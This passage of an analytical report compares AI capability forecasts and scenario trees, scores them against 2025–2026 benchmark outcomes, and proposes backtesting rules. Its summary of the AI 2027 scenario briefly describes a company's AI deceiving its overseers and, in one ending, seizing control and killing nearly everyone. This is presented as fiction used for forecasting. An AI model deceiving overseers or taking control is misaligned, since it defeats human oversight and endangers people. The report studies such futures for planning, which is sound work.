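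The centre built the set by morphological analysis, which involves listing the main uncertainties and working through their combinations. It chose nine yes-or-no conditions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether major powers sign a binding safety agreement. These have 512 (2⁹) possible combinations. The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and revised the storylines with the help of 20 outside experts.

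The number of scenarios that share a feature doesn't indicate how likely that feature is. For example, the team left out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse because they mattered less to policymakers, though it acknowledged that they were plausible. A reader who judged likelihood by counting scenarios would therefore overestimate the risk from open-weight models.

The Centre for Future Generations considered adding likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that lead there rather than which one was most probable. It included yearly figures for training compute and for RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of AI research tasks on which the best score in 2024 was 0.75. Scores rise by roughly 0.05 to 0.1 a year in the gradual scenarios and 0.2 to 0.25 in the fast ones. Leaving aside special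 events in the stories, they reach 0.9 to 1.05 and 1.35 to 1.5 respectively by the end of 2027, far enough apart to tell which group is closer to reality. But the team derived these figures from its stories, so they illustrate the scenarios but don't make them any more likely.

The UK Government Office for Science used morphological analysis to develop five scenarios for 2030. They differ in how capable and safe AI is, who controls it, how people use it and the state of international relations. The titles are *Unpredictable Advanced AI*, *AI Disrupts the Workforce*, *AI "Wild West"*, *Advanced AI on a Knife Edge* and *AI Disappoints*. In the fourth, a large developer launches a system that it claims is artificial general intelligence, and evidence seems to support this. The office offers the scenarios as aids to planning, not predictions, and gives no probabilities. A benchmark score alone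 could not show which scenario was coming true, because the scenarios combine capability with ownership, regulation and public reaction.

### A split that follows a decision

The ending of the centre's Plateau scenario depends on a training run in 2027, in which a leading company uses five times as much compute as any earlier public model used. If the gains are modest, investment falls and society adapts to slower progress. If the run succeeds, open models of similar ability soon follow, and criminals use them for a wave of cyberattacks. A benchmark could help show which branch had begun.

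AI 2027, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, follows a single path that splits into two endings. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates more and more of its own research. In autumn 2027 the company finds evidence that its most advanced AI is deceiving it, and a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using that system. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using it, and AI eventually takes control and kills nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company returns to safer, more transparent systems, and people keep control.

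AI is equally capable in both branches when they split, so a better benchmark would not help predict the ending, and a tree fitted to benchmark scores could not contain this branch point. The relevant evidence would be about who is on the committee, what their incentives are and how convincing they find the warning signs. The vote is a decision node for an official on the committee, but an outside planner would need the probability of each ending under each policy that might influence the vote. AI 2027 gives no probability for either ending.

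A single path can still produce a forecast. Kokotajlo compares its dated events with reality, estimates how fast the world is moving relative to the story, and stretches the remaining dates to match. In August 2026, he calculated that coding would be largely automated by mid-2027 at 75 percent of the story's pace, or by early 2028 at 60 percent. This method assumes that the world differs from the story only in speed, so it works poorly if events take a path the story doesn't describe.

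### The AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, also maintain a simulation that does produce probabilities. Its central quantity is effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI can do more of the coding and research at AI companies, which speeds up improvements in algorithms and so raises effective compute further. The simulation also uses forecasts of computing power and human research labour.

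Each forecaster sets distributions for the uncertain parameters, and the paths simulated from them form a scenario fan. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and their update in November use three milestones:

- Automated Coder: the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would, roughly, rather rely only on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
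- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

These definitions more directly describe what matters than a 40-hour time horizon does, but they are much harder to check. Companies are unlikely to dismiss their engineers to settle a forecast, so judges would have to infer the answer from surveys and internal data.

Benchmark data help calibrate the model. It assumes that the ECI rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, and was set in August 2026 so that the frontier stood at 161 and was rising by 15 points a year. The model originally used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. The forecasters came to see serious problems with this, because nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to that milestone, and small differences in how sharply the trend bends upwards lead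 to very different dates.

In August they added two other ways of estimating the requirement. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(required uplift − 1)/(current uplift − 1)]

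Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. These give 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months, and so a date of May 2028. The other rows below apply the same formula to other values from the update.

| Current uplift | Doubling time | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 4 (Anthropic's internal survey) | 3.5 months | May 2027 |
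| 1.04 (close to Kokotajlo's lower limit) | 5 months | April 2030 |

Kokotajlo got almost the same date from the full model with all three methods, which made him more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because one person chose the parameters for all of them and the methods share the same assumptions about effective compute. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that the forecasters mostly avoided looking at results while choosing parameters, but that they may still have favoured their existing views.

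They also adjust the results by hand. Brendan Halstead, for example, thought a 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident, so he reduced it to 60 percent. He then reweighted the simulated paths to fit his own distribution of dates, much as the linear version of moment matching chooses probabilities for fixed branch values.

### Three revisions in 2026

| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
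|---|---|---|---|
| Before April | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to METR's new task suite and to strong results from new models. In response, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo, so he lowered his estimate of the 80 percent time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. If the doubling time stays at four months, that change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months.

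The August change was smaller and coincided with the new methods. The group also clarified that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Some forecasters had already been assuming this, but for the others, part of any change in their forecasts may come from answering a different question.

The largest revision came in November, after METR's study of Anthropic implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated paths that matched the new estimate, and the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher among those paths was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the date moved later, because this implied slower growth between May and November. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters concluded that the milestone would probably arrive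 in 2027, and they gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

Filtering the paths in this way is like moving to one node of a scenario tree and discarding the futures that no longer pass through it. This is sound if the model is right, but a result that had less than a 4 percent chance under the model is also evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose a forecaster had given a 10 percent chance to a quite different account of AI progress, under which the speed-up had a 40 percent probability. Observing the speed-up would raise the chance of that account to just over half. The filtered paths all come from the original model, so they would then be a poor guide to what follows. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

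New evidence can also make forecasts less certain. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project said it expected another year of data to reduce uncertainty on average, but that uncertainty could grow if progress looked slower, because the possible dates would then spread over more years.

### The dispute over probabilities

Probabilities help readers see when a result is surprising. The group had published a distribution, so anyone could see that the new estimate in November was far out in its tail and needed explaining. By contrast, the OECD's four classes together cover everything from no progress to AI that surpasses people, so almost no result in 2030 could prove the set wrong. Probabilities also let a planner compare the downsides of acting and waiting, as the regulator did.

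The case against probabilities is that they may reflect the forecaster more than AI. McCaslin and colleagues' two camps differed by a factor of 67 on the chance of extinction. In a LessWrong discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, a commenter gave dates for several milestones and soon revised them, admitting that these views "aren't that stable on reflection". Even after the November evidence, thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, while the AI Futures Project considered it likely. Naam objects that many prominent forecasts use the same kind of time-horizon data, which he thinks misrepresent real work. If he is right, those forecasts could share an error, and their agreement could be mistaken for precision.

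Sarma and colleagues recommend planning without assigning odds to scenarios, which works well for finding plans that would fail badly. Similarly, thezvi warns against any plan that works only if the crucial events happen in 2027, or only if they don't. But a government with a limited budget can't prepare fully for every contingency, and choosing which ones to prepare for involves a judgment about likelihood, even if nobody writes it down.

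Publishing a range is a better way to avoid false precision than publishing no forecast. Lifland's August forecast for an Automated Coder had a median of January 2030, but its 10th and 90th percentiles were June 2027 and October 2070. The 43-year range makes the uncertainty clear, though readers who see only the median might think the forecast is precise.

A planner may not need an exact probability either. The regulator's late scheme was worthwhile if the chance of harm exceeded 47 percent. Suppose the harm occurs if an Automated Coder arrives by January 2030. In August, Kokotajlo put the probability of that at a little under 90 percent, Halstead at 60 percent and Lifland at 50 percent, so all three forecasts supported building the scheme.

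More importantly, all three probabilities assume no deliberate slowdown. A 25 percent chance of a slowdown that delayed the milestone past January 2030 would lower Halstead's figure to 45 percent and Lifland's to about 38, both below the threshold. The forecasters' disagreement would then affect the decision, and so would the likelihood of political choices to slow development, which none of them had estimated. Scenario probabilities are therefore most useful as ranges with their conditions stated, checked against the probability at which the decision changes.

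None of these projects fits a scenario tree to benchmark data, and another search found no published example that does, by moment matching or any other method. The tree by McCaslin and colleagues does not use benchmark data, while the AI Futures Model does but produces a fan of simulated paths. Grouping those paths by the ECI or time horizon that planners would see at each review would turn the fan into a tree, although many of the probabilities would still come from the forecasters' judgment.

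| Project | Branches | Source of probabilities | Data used | Can the milestones be checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCaslin and colleagues | Yes-or-no events before 2100 | Individual forecasters | Interviews and surveys | Mostly, though some need expert panels |
| OECD | Four classes for 2030 | None | Benchmarks, trends and interviews | Partly, because task lengths overlap |
| Centre for Future Generations | Five scenarios, each with two endings | None | Expert feedback, compute trends and RE-Bench | Partly, through yearly RE-Bench and compute figures |
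| UK Government Office for Science | Five scenarios for 2030 | None | Combinations of five uncertainties | Only loosely |
| AI 2027 | Two endings after a committee's decision | None for the endings | Trend forecasts and a detailed story | Many dated events can be |
| AI Futures Model | Simulated paths, with no nodes | Parameter distributions and judgment | Time horizons, ECI, coding uplift and revenue | With difficulty, because they depend on what companies would prefer |

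## How AI capability scenarios have fared against events

A single outcome rarely proves a probability right or wrong. If a tree gives a milestone a 17 percent chance and the milestone arrives, the tree may be badly built, or an unlikely event may have happened. Scoring rules measure how well the stated probabilities fit what happened, and can be used to compare forecasters on the same events.

AI forecasts can be scored against only about two years of results, most of them from a few benchmarks. Progress was usually faster than forecasters expected, but the size of their error depends heavily on the benchmark, the group of forecasters and the grading method.

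### Scores for branches, dates and ranges

The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a node with several branches, the score is the sum of these squares over all the branches. The logarithmic score is −ln(*q*), where *q* is the forecast probability of the outcome that occurred. Lower scores are better for both measures.

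In the five-model example, the straight line gave a 17 percent chance that the time horizon would reach 40 hours within a year, and the random walk with a fixed drift gave 32 percent.

| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Logarithmic score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Logarithmic score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 0.69 | 1.77 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| 32% | 0.46 | 1.14 | 0.10 | 0.39 |

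If the horizon reaches 40 hours, the random walk will have the better result on both scores, but the evidence in its favour will be modest. It gave that outcome 1.9 times the probability that the line did, so someone who had considered the two models equally likely should then put the random walk at 65 percent.

Both rules are proper, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If the true probability is *r* and the forecast is *p*, the expected Brier score is *r*(1 − *r*) + (*p* − *r*)². The first term is unavoidable chance variation, and the second is the penalty for a wrong probability. If the true probability is 32 percent, the first term is 0.218 and the penalty for forecasting 17 percent is only 0.0225. The average gap between the scores of a 17 percent forecast and a 32 percent forecast would reach two standard errors only after about 155 independent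 events of this kind.

The two scores differ most when an event that a forecaster considered nearly impossible happens. The Brier score for a yes-or-no event never exceeds 1, but the logarithmic score has no upper limit. One of the AI Futures Project's models gave a probability below 4 percent to the AI-driven speed-up that METR's study of Anthropic later implied. If the study's estimate is right, the model's logarithmic score is above 3.2, nearly twice that of the 17 percent forecast.

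Logarithmic scores also add up along a path. In the regulator's original tree, a fast year (probability 0.4) followed by a crossing (0.7) scores 0.916 + 0.357 = 1.273, the same as −ln(0.28), so a modeller can trace a bad score to the stage that caused it.

For a forecast of a date, the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*t*) − *H*(*t*))² d*t*

*F*(*t*) is the forecast probability that the milestone has arrived by time *t*, and *H*(*t*) is 0 before it arrives and 1 afterwards. The integral adds up the Brier scores for whether the milestone has arrived by each date, so the result is in units of time. Suppose a forecaster expects a milestone in 12, 18 or 24 months, with probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 percent. If it arrives at 12 months, the score is 3.75 months. A forecaster who was certain of 18 months would score 6. If the milestone arrives at 18 months,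 the certain forecaster scores a perfect 0 and the cautious one 0.75.

Coverage, a simpler check on ranges, is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecaster's intervals. For 90 percent intervals, it should be about 90 percent. Very wide intervals pass this test easily, so coverage is informative only alongside their width or a proper score.

### One path through the tree

In the two-stage time-horizon tree, the first year leads to only one of three nodes, so the second-year probabilities below the other two can never be tested. If the first year isn't slow, for example, the tree's forecasts for what follows a slow year could be very wrong without anyone finding out.

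Scoring several milestones on the same path adds less evidence than it seems to. If the horizon grows quickly, it passes 20, 30 and 40 hours early, and three forecasts fail for one reason. Milestones on different benchmarks tend to move together too. For *n* milestones whose forecast errors all have a correlation of ρ with one another, the equivalent number of independent errors is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

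Ten milestones with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

The single path that events take can be strong evidence against a scenario tree that gave it almost no probability, but it isn't enough to tell whether a branch should have been given 20 percent or 40 percent.

### A backtest of six methods

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six forecasting methods on past data before using one to predict future capabilities. Two of the methods fit an S-shaped curve directly from a model's release date or training compute to its benchmark score. The other four first fit a straight line from date or compute to a general measure of capability, then an S-shaped curve from that measure to the benchmark score.

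One of the general measures is PC-1, the first principal component of a table of benchmark scores, meaning the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. The other is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers.

The backtest used 38 models with scores on six benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date and split them into four equal groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table shows the typical error (the root mean square) for frontier models, in percentage points.

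| General measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None (one step) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was a better predictor than compute in both two-step comparisons and a slightly worse one in the one-step comparison. The ranking is uncertain because each test group contained few frontier models. Some test periods lasted only two months, so the errors are weak evidence of how the methods perform a year ahead.

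For the real forecast, Pimpale and colleagues chose the second-best method, which predicts Elo rating from date and then benchmark score from Elo rating. Developers rarely disclose the training compute of frontier models, and many of these models lack the benchmark scores needed for PC-1, but nearly all have an Elo rating.

"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" makes two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The "low-elicitation" forecast assumes a simple scaffold, and the "high-elicitation" forecast assumes the best public one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of the problems with the paper's simple scaffold and 62 percent with the best public scaffold. For January 2026, the paper predicts 54 percent with low elicitation and 87 percent with high.

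### The forecasts and the outcomes

The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9 percent, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, so the high forecast was six points too high. Checking the low forecast would require running the same simple scaffold on the models of January 2026, and no such result exists.

The Epoch AI analysis, a joint project with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, also scores forecasts for the end of 2025 from a survey of 421 people. The analysis gives outcomes for two other benchmarks on which Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores: Cybench, which tests cybersecurity skills, and RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks.

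| Benchmark | Best score around the end of 2024 | Pimpale and colleagues, for January 2026 | Survey median, for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 (low elicitation) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | – | 40% | 40.7% |

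The method's forecast was slightly too high on SWE-bench Verified, 16 points too low on Cybench, and far too low on RE-Bench. Pimpale and colleagues expected AI to match human experts on RE-Bench, a score of 1, around December 2026. It did so about a year earlier, which was within their wide 95 percent interval of August 2025 to May 2033. The RE-Bench outcome is somewhat uncertain because it covers only five of the seven tasks.

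A useful forecast should at least be more accurate than assuming no change. On SWE-bench Verified, assuming the score would stay at 71.7 percent would have given an error of 9.2 points. The forecast was off by 6.1 points, about a third less. Its error was smaller than the no-change error by about two-thirds on Cybench and by less than a quarter on RE-Bench.

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because most of their data came from before reasoning models. The results on Cybench and RE-Bench fit that warning. The result on SWE-bench Verified may not, but that benchmark turned out to be flawed.

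### A ceiling that the curve did not have

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model often failed. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the problems, such as tests that require a specific function name missing from the problem description.

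That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the full set. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6 percent. Pimpale and colleagues assumed a maximum score of 100 percent, so their method could not predict a slowdown near 80 percent. Before the audit was available, Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions explained the slowdown, because other analyses put the error rate at 5 to 10 percent.

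Another flaw raises scores. OpenAI found that all the frontier models it tested could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, which means the models had seen that material in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning referred to release notes containing the missing information. The 80.9 percent score therefore reflects a mix of real ability, faulty tests and remembered answers, so the six-point error is not enough to determine whether coding ability grew more slowly than the method predicted.

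### The pace of AI 2027

AI 2027 has no branch probabilities to score, so Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, measured how fast events were moving relative to the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) calculates a "pace of progress" for each quantitative prediction, where 100 percent means that events are keeping up with the scenario and 50 percent means that they are moving half as fast. In February 2026, they estimated the overall pace at about 65 percent. A July note raised the estimate to about 75 percent, based on a preliminary analysis of newer data.

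OpenAI's valuation, for example, rose at roughly a third of the pace in AI 2027. The company was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached that figure in October, so the increase took about six months instead of two. Revenue, however, was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

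The overall pace depends on how these different results are weighted. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average by category, which gives a pace between 58 and 66 percent of the story's. The individual predictions have a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The table applies each pace evenly to the story's timeline, starting from April 2025. In the story, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027.

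| Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The choice of average therefore moves the first date by almost a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo don't treat these stretched dates as a forecast, because they expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly. At the 65 percent pace, that slower growth would delay the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

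The starting values also matter. METR's 80 percent time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as a central path from AI 2027's forecasting model. But the graph originally published contained an error, and compared with that curve, the time horizon grew only 0.66 times as fast. AI Futures Project's estimate of how much AI speeds up software research also looks behind schedule, mainly because the group lowered its estimate for early 2025. In a reply to a reader, it acknowledged that this arguably makes the grading too harsh.

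None of these numbers measures calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. A pace below 100 percent doesn't show that the forecasters expected progress too soon. As Benjamin Todd points out in a comparison of AI forecasts, AI 2027 describes its authors' most likely path, which is earlier than their median. Suppose a forecaster's most likely date for a milestone is 24 months away and the median is 36. Even if the forecaster's probabilities are perfect, the milestone has a 50 percent chance of taking 36 months or more, which is a pace of 67 percent or less when measured against the 24-month date.

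The authors graded their own work and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on track. But they published every quantitative prediction and its result in a spreadsheet, so readers can choose different weights.

### Panels that expected too little

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares some of the panel's forecasts with results up to October 2026. He joined the panel in August 2025, so he also scores his own forecasts.

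| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 percent time horizon | Most panellists: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most panellists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
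| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were too low, and most panellists' forecasts were even lower. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, readers would have done well to assume that anything the leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months.

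The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians may need several years to validate the result. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

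Several features of the comparison could exaggerate how much the forecasts underestimated progress. Most importantly, scoring forecasts for the end of 2026 in October can show that some were too low, but not that any were too high, because the year isn't over. For example, Todd's own prediction of $225 billion in revenue for frontier AI companies may turn out too high, but it doesn't yet count as a miss.

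The benchmarks in the table also test mathematics and programming, where progress has been unusually fast. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment. Panellists answered precise questions, while company leaders made public statements that leave more room for interpretation.

Todd's record is also too short to judge his calibration. In three of his five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within his interval, and in the other two he predicted slower progress than occurred. If these had been 80 percent intervals, a calibrated forecaster would have had a 26 percent chance of missing at least two of the five, assuming independent errors.

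By contrast, the survey of 421 people had a median forecast of 40 percent for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right. Months after the survey, Todd forecast 32 percent for the end of 2026, and most LEAP panellists forecast even less. If the two questions counted scores in the same way, the choice of forecasters made more difference than several extra months of information.

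AI Digest recruited its respondents mainly through X and its newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their expectations suited a year of rapid progress, but they might have forecast badly in a slow one. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and that later respondents were generally more optimistic. The median therefore combines forecasts made with different information.

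The survey also included probabilities, which allow proper scoring. It asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating in four areas during 2025.

| Risk area | Median probability of a higher rating | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
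| Persuasion | 40% | OpenAI removed the category | None |

The average of the three scores is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent every time. Three related decisions by one company are too few to show that the respondents lacked skill. But although they predicted benchmark scores well, they did no better than chance on what those capabilities would lead to. They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

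Todd gives two reasons for his own low forecasts. In early 2025, he didn't know whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast and slow trends. A scenario tree would have helped, because each trend can have its own branch instead of being averaged into a midpoint that neither implies. He also thought in percentage points, so he failed to see that going from 10 to 20 percent on a benchmark is about as large a step as going from 2 to 4. Working in log-odds would have avoided this mistake.

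### An old trend line and newer models

The same change of pace made a simple extrapolation too low. Malo and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of METR's time horizons, using only frontier models released in 2023 and 2024. They found that all eight frontier models measured since were above the line. The median ratio of actual to predicted horizon was 3.6, or about 1.8 doublings.

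If each model had an independent, even chance of being above the line, the chance of all eight being above it would be 1 in 256. But if horizons behave more like a random walk, all eight results may reflect one large step early in 2025, in which case they are closer to one surprising result than to eight independent ones.

Malo and colleagues also chose the cut-off, just before coding agents arrived in February 2025, already knowing what had followed. Their data came from METR's current record, which includes corrections and a task suite that did not exist at the end of 2024. The comparison shows that the older trend was too slow, but a forecaster at the time would have had somewhat different numbers.

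In their projections from the full record, a line fitted to data since 2023 reaches a 40-hour working week around December 2026, and one fitted to data since 2019 reaches it in November 2027. The November report by Kinniment and colleagues suggests that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was already at about that level. If so, the first projection was about three months too late and the second about 14.

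### Milestones without a clear answer

Whether AI has reached the 40-hour milestone depends on which measurements count. METR's older task suite is unreliable above 16 hours, so it can't be used to tell whether a model has reached 40, and the November result comes from a suite with new tasks.

A forecaster who had not specified the version could defend at least three ways of scoring the 17 and 32 percent forecasts. The table shows the logarithmic score under each.

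| Rule | Recorded outcome | Straight line (17%) | Random walk (32%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the new suite | At least 40 hours | 1.77 | 1.14 |
| Use the old suite and score what it can show | At least 16 hours | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Use the old suite and require a yes or no at 40 hours | None | No score | No score |

The straight line does better under the second rule because it gave an 89 percent chance of at least 16 hours, compared with 78 percent for the random walk. Which model looks better therefore depends on the rule, so anyone who chooses the rule after seeing the result can also choose which model comes out ahead.

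Other milestones have become difficult or impossible to judge for different reasons. OpenAI removed the persuasion category, which cancelled one survey question. Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, but by then OpenAI had stopped reporting results and had urged other developers to do the same. Even if a model passes 90 percent, the reason could be exposure to the benchmark in training more than skill.

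Moving to a successor benchmark may only postpone the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, the best scores on SWE-Bench Pro's public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and OpenAI then audited that benchmark for flaws too.

### A sounder test

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is a good example to follow for part of the work. It estimates how high a score models can reach with a given amount of training compute, after developers have refined them with further training. It defines that score as the 98th percentile, which only 2 percent of models should exceed.

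They divided thousands of open-weight models into four consecutive periods, then fitted curves to each of the first three periods and tested them on the next. They compared an S-shaped curve with a more flexible curve and with simple baselines, including a constant that ignores compute. They measured accuracy with the pinball loss, a proper score for percentiles. At the 98th percentile, this loss penalizes a curve that is too low 49 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount.

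In the later periods, the share of models below the S-shaped curve was off by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the constant. The flexible curve fitted the original data about equally well but was off by 2.4 points later. In mathematics, more of the new models exceeded the curve than expected, a sign that the relationship was changing. This task was easier than forecasting a frontier milestone, because Zhang and colleagues looked only one period of about three months ahead, and only at amounts of compute already covered by the earlier data.

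A test for capability trees needs longer forecasts and stricter rules about data. It could work as follows:

1. Save the benchmark record as it stood on each forecast date.
2. Fit the tree to that record, forecast the next year or two, then move the starting date forward and repeat. The forecasts should reach as far ahead as the decisions they are meant to inform.
3. Score simple alternatives on the same dates, including no change and a straight line on the transformed scale. A tree that can't beat the straight line isn't worth its extra parameters.
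4. Register the milestones before the results are known, with the benchmark version, scaffold, treatment of cheating and date of resolution.
5. State in advance what happens if the benchmark changes. The forecaster could convert scores using models measured on both versions, accept a named successor, or cancel the question.

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* recommends similar precautions. It also asks forecasters to report which sources share data or methods.

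Later probabilities in a tree depend on earlier events, so forecasters should register probabilities for every node in advance, including nodes they don't expect events to reach. Otherwise they could adjust the second-year probabilities after seeing the first year, and nobody could tell whether the original tree was good or only the revision was. Revising a tree is sensible, but the new version should get its own score.

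Even a well-designed test will take years to become informative. Eight one-year forecasts, started quarterly from January 2024 to October 2025, cover less than three years in total because neighbouring forecasts share nine of their twelve months. Scoring the whole forecast distribution instead of a single threshold gives more information about forecast accuracy from each outcome.

Some of the records needed to check forecasts against events now exist. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited people to register predictions for benchmark scores, company revenue, AI's effect on research speed, and public opinion. After 2026 ends, those predictions can be checked and compared with the 2025 round.
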